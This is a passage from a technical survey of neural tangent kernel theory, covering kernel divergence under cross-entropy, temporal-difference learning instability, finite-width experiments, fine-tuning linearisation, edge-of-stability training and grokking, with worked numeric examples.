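| $\eta\kappa t$ | Output from $u_0=0$ | Output from $u_0=2$ | Gap | Gap under squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 2.81 | 0.63 | 0.00009 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 4.65 | 0.08 | practically 0 |
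| 1,000 | 6.90 | 6.91 | 0.008 | practically 0 |

The gap between the two starts shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ instead of exponentially, because a confident and correct prediction produces almost no gradient to reduce it.

A neural network's parameters must move without limit to produce outputs that grow without limit. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, prove that the kernel therefore cannot stay fixed over unlimited training. If it stayed close to its infinite-width limit, whose matrix has smallest eigenvalue $\kappa_{\min}>0$, the smallest eigenvalue of the finite-width matrix would stay above some positive number. The loss would then fall at a rate of at least that number times the squared length of $p(u)-y$, so it would go to zero and every output would go to plus or minus infinity. The parameters would diverge, and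 so would the kernel, contradicting the assumption. At any finite width, some kernel value therefore eventually differs from its infinite-width value by at least $\kappa_{\min}/(2n^2)$.

Yu and colleagues tested this on six points on a circle with alternating labels. The outputs of a network with 2,000 units per layer kept growing at all six points over 10,000 steps. When they trained on MNIST to separate odd from even digits, the kernel values they tracked also drifted away over 100,000 passes through the data. They do not prove that the kernel grows to infinity, and they give no rate for its drift. A wide network still stays close to the fixed-kernel equation early in training.

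Keeping the outputs finite restores the kernel regime. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* if either the loss includes a penalty $\tfrac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ on the distance from the starting parameters, or the target gives every class a probability above zero (label smoothing), for example 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. The gap between a wide network and its linearisation is then at most of order one over the square root of the width, up to a logarithmic factor, throughout training. With more than two classes and no penalty, the result applies to the predicted probabilities, because these do not change when the same number is added to every output.

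Linearising the network does not make the equation linear here, since the probability is still a curved function of the output. The end state nevertheless has a formula. With the penalty, the final training outputs satisfy

$$K\big(p(u_\infty)-y\big)+\lambda u_\infty=\lambda u_0 .$$

If $G(z)=K(p(z)-y)+\lambda z$ denotes the left side as a function of the outputs, the solution is $u_\infty=G^{-1}(\lambda u_0)$. The prediction on any input is then

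$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+K(x,X)K^{-1}\left(u_\infty-u_0\right).$$

For squared error, $p(z)$ becomes $z$, and these formulas reduce to the ones for decay toward the starting parameters. For cross-entropy, $G$ has to be inverted numerically. This takes no network training, so Plenk and colleagues drew many random initial functions and computed the final prediction for each. The spread of these predictions closely matched that of separately trained networks.

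For one example with kernel value 1, the end states are:

| Target for class 1 | Penalty $\lambda$ | Final output from $u_0=0$ | Final output from $u_0=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | grows without limit | grows without limit |
| 1 | 0.01 | 3.36 | 3.93 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 2.94 | 2.94 |

Label smoothing lets the initial function fade completely on the training inputs. The penalty leaves a gap of 0.57, or 28% of the initial gap, while the same penalty with squared error would leave 1%. Cross-entropy has only a small gradient on confident predictions, so even a small penalty keeps the output near its initial value.

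When Plenk and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment, the kernel diverged with the labels 1 and 0. With label smoothing it levelled off, but only after moving noticeably. With a penalty of 0.01 it stayed almost constant, even in a fairly narrow network. This difference is consistent with their theorem, in which label smoothing without a penalty can require a much larger width.

When there is a penalty, the theorem also needs the loss to be convex in the outputs, meaning that it curves upward everywhere. In one counterexample, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and a target of 0.5, with $\lambda=0.01$. A model that starts at an output of 5.5 stops at 5.24, a probability of 0.995. For the same start, the penalised loss has a second minimum at an output of 0.98, so the condition for the end state has more than one solution.

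### Moving targets

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Many methods estimate the value of each state, meaning the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward $k$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Temporal-difference learning (TD learning) updates the value of a state toward the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the model's own value for the next state. The label therefore includes one of the model's own predictions and changes as the model trains.

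Suppose the model is a table with a separate parameter for each state, so that $K$ is the identity. Let $V$ be the vector of values, $R$ the expected rewards, and $P$ the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another under a fixed way of acting, the policy. If every step updates all states, the equation is

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=-\eta\,(V-R-\gamma PV)=-\eta\,(I-\gamma P)\,V+\eta R .$$

The moving part of the label has joined the homogeneous part, and only the rewards remain in the driving term. The equation is still linear. Its solution, which *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives with time measured in units of $1/\eta$, is

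$$V_t=V^\pi+e^{-\eta(I-\gamma P)t}\,(V_0-V^\pi),$$

where $V^\pi=(I-\gamma P)^{-1}R$ are the true values. The initial function $V_0$ always fades in a table. A mode of $P$ with eigenvalue $\mu$ fades at the rate $\eta(1-\gamma\mu)$, and no eigenvalue of a matrix of transition probabilities exceeds 1 in size.

*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) shows that an equal offset in all values fades most slowly. Each row of $P$ adds up to 1, so this offset has eigenvalue 1 and fades at the rate $\eta(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\eta=0.1$, its half-life is $0.693/0.001$, or about 693 steps, compared with about 7 for fixed labels at the same learning rate. If every value is too high by 1, every target is too high by 0.99, so the model corrects only the difference of 0.01.

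Using more observed rewards before relying on the model's own prediction shortens the delay. With ten rewards, the discount on the prediction is $0.99^{10}\approx0.904$, and the half-life of the offset drops to about 72 steps.

For large problems a table is impractical, so states share parameters. In a linear model with kernel matrix $K$, the equation becomes

$$\frac{du}{dt}=-\eta\,KD\,(u-R-\gamma Pu),$$

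where the diagonal matrix $D$ records how often training updates each state. The matrix $KD(I-\gamma P)$ can have negative eigenvalues even though $K$ has none. Along such a mode, the initial function grows.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a small example in 1997. A single parameter $w$ gives the value $w$ to one state and $2w$ to another. The first state leads to the second, the second leads back to itself, and all rewards are zero, so the correct parameter is $w=0$. van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, consider what happens when training updates only the first state. Its target is $\gamma\cdot2w$, so one step gives

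$$w_{k+1}=w_k+\eta\,(2\gamma-1)\,w_k .$$

Once $\gamma$ exceeds one half, the parameter grows from any nonzero starting value. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\eta=0.1$, it grows by 9.8% per step and after 100 steps is about 11,500 times its initial value. Raising the value of the first state raises its target by almost twice as much, so each update widens the gap between them.

Updating the second state moves $w$ back toward zero, because its target $2\gamma w$ is closer to zero than its value $2w$. If training updates both states equally often, the changes add up to $\eta(6\gamma-5)w$, and $w$ diverges only for $\gamma>5/6$. *Chaining Value Functions for Off-Policy Learning* (2022) reports the divergence at $\gamma=0.99$ with this equal weighting. At that discount, preventing divergence takes at least 25 updates of the second state for each update of the first. A program that learns from its own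 behaviour makes enough of these updates if it stays in the second state long enough, but one that learns from other data (off-policy learning) may not.

A common remedy is to compute the targets with a frozen copy of the model and refresh the copy periodically. Between refreshes the labels are fixed, so the ordinary training equation holds. St-Arnaud and colleagues use this to extend their analysis of changing batches to TD learning. In the two-state example, however, each long period of training on the first state moves $w$ to $2\gamma$ times its frozen value, which nearly doubles it when $\gamma=0.99$. The frozen copy therefore only slows the divergence, as van Hasselt and colleagues note. It also slows forgetting in a table. With the same $\gamma$, each refresh reduces the constant offset by only 1%, so halving it takes 69 refreshes.

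For models linear in their parameters, *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy RL* (2025) gives exact conditions for convergence. The equations for the final parameters must have a solution, and the powers of the matrix applied at each update must converge. The question is harder for neural networks because the kernel can also change. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) proves results for noisy training of two-layer networks outside the kernel regime, but the regularisation that stabilises training also biases the learned values.

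Practical programs add two nonlinear steps. They usually build the target from the action that currently looks best, so the equation changes whenever that choice changes. Many also train with Adam, which makes each update depend on past errors. *AdamO* (2026) derives a separate stability criterion for that combination.

van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often values diverge in practice. They trained variants of the deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, on 57 Atari games with 336 settings per game and three runs each. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between $-1$ and 1, no true value can exceed 100 in size. With targets from the current network, the estimates passed 100 in 61% of runs. Frozen copies made this much rarer, and larger networks made it more common. Estimates often rose above a million, but they typically fell back below 100, and no run diverged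 without bound.

A small change to the two-state example reproduces this pattern. van Hasselt and colleagues replaced the values $w$ and $2w$ with $w(1+v)$ and $w(2+v)$, where $v$ is a second trainable parameter that starts at zero. Because $w$ and $v$ multiply each other, the kernel changes during training. The values first grew, as in the original example, and then returned to zero.

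## How well does the linear equation describe real networks?

The solutions above assume that the kernel stays fixed during training. In a network of ordinary width the kernel changes, so their accuracy depends on how far it changes and in which directions.

### What still holds when the kernel moves

Under gradient flow on squared error, the residual $r=u-y$ of any network obeys

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-\eta K_t\,r .$$

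Let $\kappa_{\min}(t)$ be the smallest eigenvalue of $K_t$. The squared length of the residual changes at the rate $-2\eta\,r^\top K_t r$, which is at most $-2\eta\,\kappa_{\min}(t)\|r\|^2$. Integrating gives

$$\|r_t\|\le \exp\left(-\eta\int_0^t\kappa_{\min}(s)\,ds\right)\|r_0\| .$$

A kernel matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the training loss never rises under gradient flow, even if the kernel changes. If the smallest eigenvalue stays above some positive number, the network eventually memorises every label. Zhao points out that this bound uses the matrix computed from the actual network and its training inputs, not the infinite-width limit.

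The bound can be very loose. Suppose a network has two outputs, and for a while only the first responds to training, so $K_t$ has diagonal entries 1 and 0. Later, only the second responds. The smallest eigenvalue of $K_t$ is zero throughout, so the bound guarantees only that the residual doesn't grow. But both errors shrink to nearly zero if each period lasts long enough.

The exact solution is simple only if the kernel's eigenvectors stay fixed, though its eigenvalues may change. The error in each mode is then its initial value times $\exp(-\eta\int_0^t\kappa_j(s)\,ds)$. In the two-parameter model $f=abx$ from the first section, the kernel rises from 2 to 6, and the remaining error at $\eta t=0.5$ is 0.27. A kernel fixed at 2 would leave 0.74. If the eigenvectors rotate, the kernels at different times no longer commute, and no single exponential describes the result.

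In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) prove a minimum convergence rate for smooth models whose initial kernel matrix has only positive eigenvalues. If the model's output starts close enough to zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant, the residual shrinks at least a quarter as fast as the slowest mode of the initial kernel. The factor of a quarter allows for changes in the kernel during training.

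### Tests at finite width

Lee and colleagues measured how much the kernel and weights changed in ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 MNIST digits for $2^{17}$ steps (about 131,000) at a range of widths. The kernel changed roughly in proportion to one over the width, which is less than their theorem allows. The relative change in the weights scaled as one over the square root of the width for the layers next to the input and output, and as one over the width for the layers in between.

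Two networks of the same finite width also start with different kernels, and this difference is larger than the change during training. A network's own initial kernel should therefore predict its training better than the infinite-width kernel. Lee and colleagues confirmed this with a network of five hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained on 256 photographs of horses and planes.

The most realistic test used a wide residual network, a type of image classifier, with 1,024 channels in each layer. The network was trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with momentum and batches of eight. Its linearisation was also trained directly, and the two agreed closely in their outputs on individual images, their losses and their accuracies.

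These settings favour the theory, because the networks were wide and the learning rates were mostly low enough for gradient flow to be a good approximation. The error of the linearisation grew with the size of the dataset, so a larger dataset needs a wider network for the same accuracy. With the cross-entropy loss, the error could become much larger late in training. Lee and colleagues still concluded that a surprising number of realistic networks may train in this regime.

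### The objection that nothing new is learned

Chizat and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion. With a fixed kernel, a network only reweights the features it had at the start. To test whether such a network would still perform well, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with the output multiplied by a constant $\alpha$ and the loss divided by $\alpha^2$. Large values of $\alpha$ force lazy training without changing the architecture. The accuracy of a VGG-11 network, a standard image classifier, dropped as $\alpha$ rose from 1 to $10^7$ and then levelled off.

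They then widened two networks seven- or eightfold to give the linearised versions a better chance.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet, standard training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Two methods with features that nobody trained on the data reached 82.3% and 84.2% on the same task, well above the linearised networks.

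The linearised networks got only 55% to 61% of their training examples right, even though they had more parameters than examples and the linear equation therefore predicts that they will eventually fit their labels. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that the kernel has many modes with half-lives far longer than the training run. Part of the gap with ordinary training is therefore due to slow optimisation, not missing features. They mention a linearised network with a specially designed, better-conditioned architecture that reached 77.4% in 2019, which is much better but still more than ten points below ordinary training.

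A smaller experiment avoids this problem. A network of three ReLU units labelled 1,000 random points in 100 dimensions, and a second network with 50 units was trained on them. When the second network started from small weights, its units could turn toward the directions of the three units that produced the labels. In runs with larger starting weights, the units moved less and the error on new points rose, until it levelled off at the error of the linearised model. Stopping training when the error on new points was lowest did not remove the difference between small and large starting weights.

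These results are consistent with the infinite-width theorems. Chizat and colleagues accept that very wide networks become lazy under the usual starting values, but they claim that the networks that perform well are far from that limit.

### How far kernels move in practice

Researchers use the kernel distance to measure how much a kernel changes. It is one minus the cosine of the angle between two kernel matrices, treated as vectors. The distance is 0 if one matrix is a multiple of the other, so it does not detect changes in overall size. In the model $f=abx$, for example, the kernel triples but the kernel distance stays zero.

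In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) measured how much the kernel changed while training ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The kernel changed rapidly during the first two or three passes through the data, then kept changing at a low, steady speed, even with a constant learning rate.

They also tested how useful the kernel was at different points in training. They trained the network normally up to some point, linearised it there, and trained only the linearised version from then on. The linear equation then starts from the partly trained function and keeps the kernel fixed as it was at that point. Linearising after three or four passes gave at most a third of the error that came from linearising at the start. Linearising after 30 to 90 of the 200 passes matched the fully trained network.

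High learning rates explain only part of the early gap. Fort and colleagues continued some runs with ordinary training at the lowest learning rate that still converged. Ordinary training beat the linearised version during the first few passes through the data, and later the two were about equal. So after the early phase, a fixed kernel describes slow training well, provided it is the learned kernel and not the initial one.

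Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, looked more closely at the later phase, using standard image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. After about 2,000 steps, the kernel's distance from any later reference point first grew and then stayed nearly constant, so the kernel kept moving but remained within a narrow cone of directions. This movement still affected test accuracy. When they switched to linearised training at step $t$ and continued to step 10,000, accuracy generally rose with $t$, even for switches well after step 2,000. They also found a case in which the kernel never settled and the two phases did not appear.

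### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning often changes a pretrained model's parameters only slightly, so a fixed kernel is more plausible there. Malladi and colleagues extended the theory to this case and proved that fine-tuning with prompts can follow a fixed kernel under certain conditions, but in their experiments it did not always do so. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable when a wide enough network is trained from pretrained weights. This result includes transformers, the architecture of language models.

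Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, enforce small movement with the penalty $\tfrac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ on the distance from the pretrained weights. They prove that the parameters then stay within a distance proportional to $(1-e^{-\lambda t})/\lambda$, which stops growing, whereas the bound without a penalty grows in proportion to $t$. They tested this on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, using LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. On SST-2, a task of judging whether a text is positive or negative, they measured:

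| Penalty $\lambda$ | Distance from the pretrained parameters | Gap between outputs and linearised outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |

A strong penalty brings the model closer to its linearisation, but with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 2, the gap was larger than with no penalty. On CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, even the strongest penalty reduced the gap by only 28%, from 1.47 to 1.06, and it lowered accuracy by five points. The proofs cover neither the cross-entropy loss nor the variant of Adam used in these runs.

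Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also propose using the kernel's condition number before fine-tuning to predict how well fine-tuning will go. Across tasks, higher condition numbers were associated with higher loss and lower accuracy. Within a task, the predictions were much weaker. On a set of Yelp reviews, the condition number ranged from 39 to 4,167 depending on which layers they trained, but accuracy varied by only 0.04 percentage points.

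### A model in which the initial function sets a delay

When the kernel does move, the initial function can play a different role from the fading remnant of the linear solution. Take a model whose output is the product of two equal weights, $u=w\cdot w$, with a single training input and label $y$. Its kernel is $2w^2+2w^2$ if the two factors share one parameter and $w^2+w^2=2u$ if they are separate parameters that start equal. With separate parameters, gradient flow gives

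$$\frac{du}{dt}=2\eta\,u\,(y-u),\qquad u_t=\frac{y}{1+\left(\frac{y}{u_0}-1\right)e^{-2\eta yt}} .$$

The output rises along an S-shaped curve and reaches half the label after $\ln(y/u_0-1)/(2\eta y)$ steps. With $y=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, that is 23 steps from $u_0=0.01$ and 46 steps from $u_0=0.0001$.

| Step | Output from $u_0=0.01$ | Output from $u_0=0.0001$ | Output from $u_0=0.01$ if the kernel stayed fixed |
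|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.0007 | 0.030 |
| 23 | 0.501 | 0.010 | 0.054 |
| 35 | 0.917 | 0.099 | 0.077 |
| 46 | 0.990 | 0.497 | 0.097 |
| 60 | 0.999 | 0.942 | 0.122 |

Starting from 0.01 and from 0.0001 produces the same curve, shifted in time. Each tenfold reduction in $u_0$ delays it by 11.5 steps. In the linear solution, by contrast, starting values this small would affect the shape of the curve almost only through the kernel. With the kernel fixed at its initial value, the output would take 342 steps to reach the half-way point from 0.01 and about 34,700 from 0.0001. Doubling the label also halves the time scale here, whereas the label does not affect the speed in the linear equation.

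A linear equation does survive in this model, but for the reciprocal of the output. Dividing the equation for $u$ by $-u^2$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac1u\right)=-2\eta y\left(\frac1u-\frac1y\right),\qquad \frac1{u_t}=e^{-2\eta yt}\,\frac1{u_0}+\left(1-e^{-2\eta yt}\right)\frac1y .$$

This is the same formula as for the cooling coffee. The reciprocal has to fall from 100 or 10,000 to 1, so small starting values cause long delays.

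### Deep linear networks with prior knowledge

The same formula reappears in larger networks. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices, with no nonlinear function between them. Its output is linear in the input, but the weights multiply one another, so the kernel changes during training. *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, by Braun, Dominé and colleagues, solves the two-layer case for a wide class of starting weights, including weights learned on an earlier task. The solution requires that the input entries be uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that the weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ start balanced, meaning $W_1W_1^\top=W_2^\top W_2$.

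If the initial function has the same patterns as the task, each pattern evolves independently and follows the S-shaped curve above, with $y$ replaced by the pattern's strength in the task. The network learns strong patterns before weak ones, so the loss falls in steps. Otherwise, the patterns influence one another until the network has aligned its weights with the task.

An exponential loss curve is weak evidence that a network kept its initial features. Braun and colleagues trained a network on a small hierarchy of plants and animals from three starting points. Small random weights gave slow, step-like learning, while large random weights and large balanced weights both gave fast exponential curves. All three networks computed the same function at the end, but only the small random and large balanced weights led to hidden layers in which the similarities between items mirrored the hierarchy.

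*Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning* (Xu and Ziyin, 2024) solves the training dynamics of a two-layer linear network of any width without assuming balance, for input data along a single direction. In this solution, the squared speed of learning is the sum of two terms. One grows with the square of the target and corresponds to feature learning. The other depends only on the inputs and the starting weights and corresponds to a fixed kernel. If the output is scaled by $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$, as in the infinite-width theory, the feature term shrinks like one over the width and the kernel term stays the same. If it is scaled by $1/\text{width}$, both terms shrink at the same rate, so feature learning remains at any width.

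As in the fixed-kernel solution, the output of this network never changes from its initial value in directions where there is no training data.

### Training at the edge of stability

With a fixed kernel, gradient descent diverges once the learning rate $\eta$ exceeds $2/\kappa_{\max}$, where $\kappa_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) recounts that Cohen and colleagues found different behavior in networks in 2021. During full-batch training at a constant learning rate, the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss, rose to $2/\eta$ and stayed there. Once the sharpness reached that value, the loss oscillated from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. For squared error, the sharpness at a perfect fit equals $\kappa_{\max}$, so $\kappa_{\max}$ settles at the value where the linear recurrence begins to fail.

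The model $f=ab$ shows how this can happen. Suppose the label is 1, the learning rate is 0.4 and the starting weights are $a=2.4$ and $b=0.5$. The kernel $a^2+b^2$ is then 6.01, above the limit of $2/\eta=5$.

| Step | Error with the real kernel | Kernel | Error if the kernel stayed at 6.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 6.01 | 0.20 |
| 3 | −0.48 | 5.40 | −0.55 |
| 7 | −0.74 | 4.12 | −2.15 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 4.26 | 5.95 |
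| 15 | −0.02 | 3.97 | −32.5 |

At first the error grows and changes sign at each step, as the recurrence predicts. But each step also multiplies $a^2-b^2$ by $1-\eta^2r^2$, where $r$ is the error, so errors of either sign bring the two weights closer to equal size. Among pairs with $ab=1$, the kernel is smallest when the weights are equal. Once the kernel stays below 5, the error decays to zero. Gradient flow leaves $a^2-b^2$ unchanged and would have ended at a kernel of 5.86.

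According to *Product-Stability* (2026), Damian and colleagues explained the effect in 2023 for general losses using the third-order term in the expansion of the loss. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) covers networks with more parameters than they need to fit the data, which have a whole surface of parameter values that fit perfectly. In directions across the surface, the error factor per step passes $-1$ and a steady state gives way to an oscillation between two sides. A coefficient computable from the loss determines whether this oscillation stays bounded. Along the surface, the parameters drift toward lower sharpness. Gan proves convergence to the surface at the stability limit under assumptions on the shape of the loss.

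The sharpness does not always rise to the limit. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that it rises only if it would stabilise above its initial value and the learning rate is small enough to allow the increase.

### Delayed generalisation as a change of kernel

A linear model trained with weight decay can take a long time to predict well on new inputs, because the remnant of the initial function fades slowly while the kernel stays fixed. A competing explanation attributes the delay to the kernel, because the network first fits its labels with its initial features, which suit the task badly, and only later learns better ones.

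In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) studied a two-layer network that learns the square of a $D$-dimensional input's component along one direction. The initial kernel has eigenvalues of order $1/D^2$ for quadratic functions and $1/D$ for linear ones. A fixed kernel therefore needs on the order of $D^2$ examples to learn the target, while a network that adapts its features needs only about $D$. When the number of examples was between $D$ and $D^2$, the network fitted the training data early but predicted new inputs well only much later.

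These runs used no weight decay, and the size of the weights grew during training, so slowly shrinking weights cannot have caused the delay. Multiplying the output by a larger constant, which makes training lazier, lengthened the delay, and a small constant removed it. For a one-layer transformer on modular addition, changing this constant alone removed the delay.

A delay without weight decay is not by itself evidence of a moving kernel, since linear regression can also produce one. Comparing the network with the fixed kernel on the same data gives stronger evidence. In the limit of a very large output constant, the network becomes regression with its initial kernel, and its final error on new inputs stays high, so training longer with that kernel would not have produced the late improvement.

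With weight decay, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that a network can switch from one regime to the other. They consider smooth networks whose output scales as a power of their weights, start them with weights multiplied by a large factor $\alpha$ and an output of zero, and train with a small decay $\lambda$. Until shortly before

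$$t=\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\ln\alpha$$

steps, the network makes the same predictions as a model with the initial kernel. Decay shrinks the weights substantially during this time, but it hardly changes their direction, and the large scale keeps training lazy. At about this time the scale has shrunk to order 1. The network then leaves the kernel solution and soon approaches one that fits the data with small weights.

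Their experiment on addition modulo 97 used a two-layer ReLU network, which the theorem excludes because ReLU is not smooth. The network fitted its training set, 40% of all number pairs, within a million steps, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed near chance until about ten times as many steps had passed. Larger starting weights and weaker weight decay both delayed this jump in accuracy. Without weight decay, the network still generalised eventually, but gradually.

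The late solution can be worse than the early one. Lyu and colleagues constructed a classification task on which the early kernel solution predicts well but the late small-weight solution does not. The network reached perfect accuracy on new inputs early in training, then lost much of it after a long plateau. They call this misgrokking.

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, supply a mechanism for what moves the kernel after the labels are fitted. For a network whose output grows with the $D$-th power of its weights, decay leaves a fraction

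$$\frac{D\lambda}{\kappa+D\lambda}$$

of each label component unfitted, as long as the kernel stays roughly constant. As in the linear model, the fraction is largest in modes with small eigenvalues, which are the patterns that the current features represent poorly. This leftover error keeps pushing the weights. For a pattern that the task needs, with eigenvalue $\Lambda$ and label component $y$, they derive for a two-layer network the approximate equation

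$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt}=\eta\left(a\,|r|-2\lambda\Lambda\right),$$

where $|r|$ is the leftover error and $a$ measures how strongly it changes the kernel. Take $a=y=1$, $\lambda=0.01$ and an initial eigenvalue of 0.1. Decay first leaves 17% of the pattern unfitted, the eigenvalue then grows to 0.99, and the leftover falls to 2%. Growth from 0.1 to 0.9 takes about $44/\eta$ steps. With a tenth of the decay it takes about $415/\eta$, because a smaller leftover error pushes more weakly.

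Pracher and colleagues trained a two-layer network on modular addition at 7,560 combinations of learning rate and decay, and a one-block transformer at 1,890. In both, the time to generalise was roughly proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$. They acknowledge that this scaling does not distinguish between the explanations, since linear models with a fixed kernel show it too. More specific evidence is that, after training accuracy had reached its maximum, the two-layer network's kernel continued to develop the wave patterns that solve modular addition.

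The mechanism rests on assumptions that the theory does not derive. The equation follows one pattern at a time and treats it as nearly independent of the others. It also takes $a$ to be positive and roughly constant, so that fitting a pattern strengthens the kernel along it. The theory also requires the output to scale as an exact power of the weights, though the transformer showed the same timing without meeting this condition. Other researchers, cited by Pracher and colleagues, found that the kernel can move substantially before the internal changes that track generalisation, so kernel movement alone does not show that a network has learned the right features.
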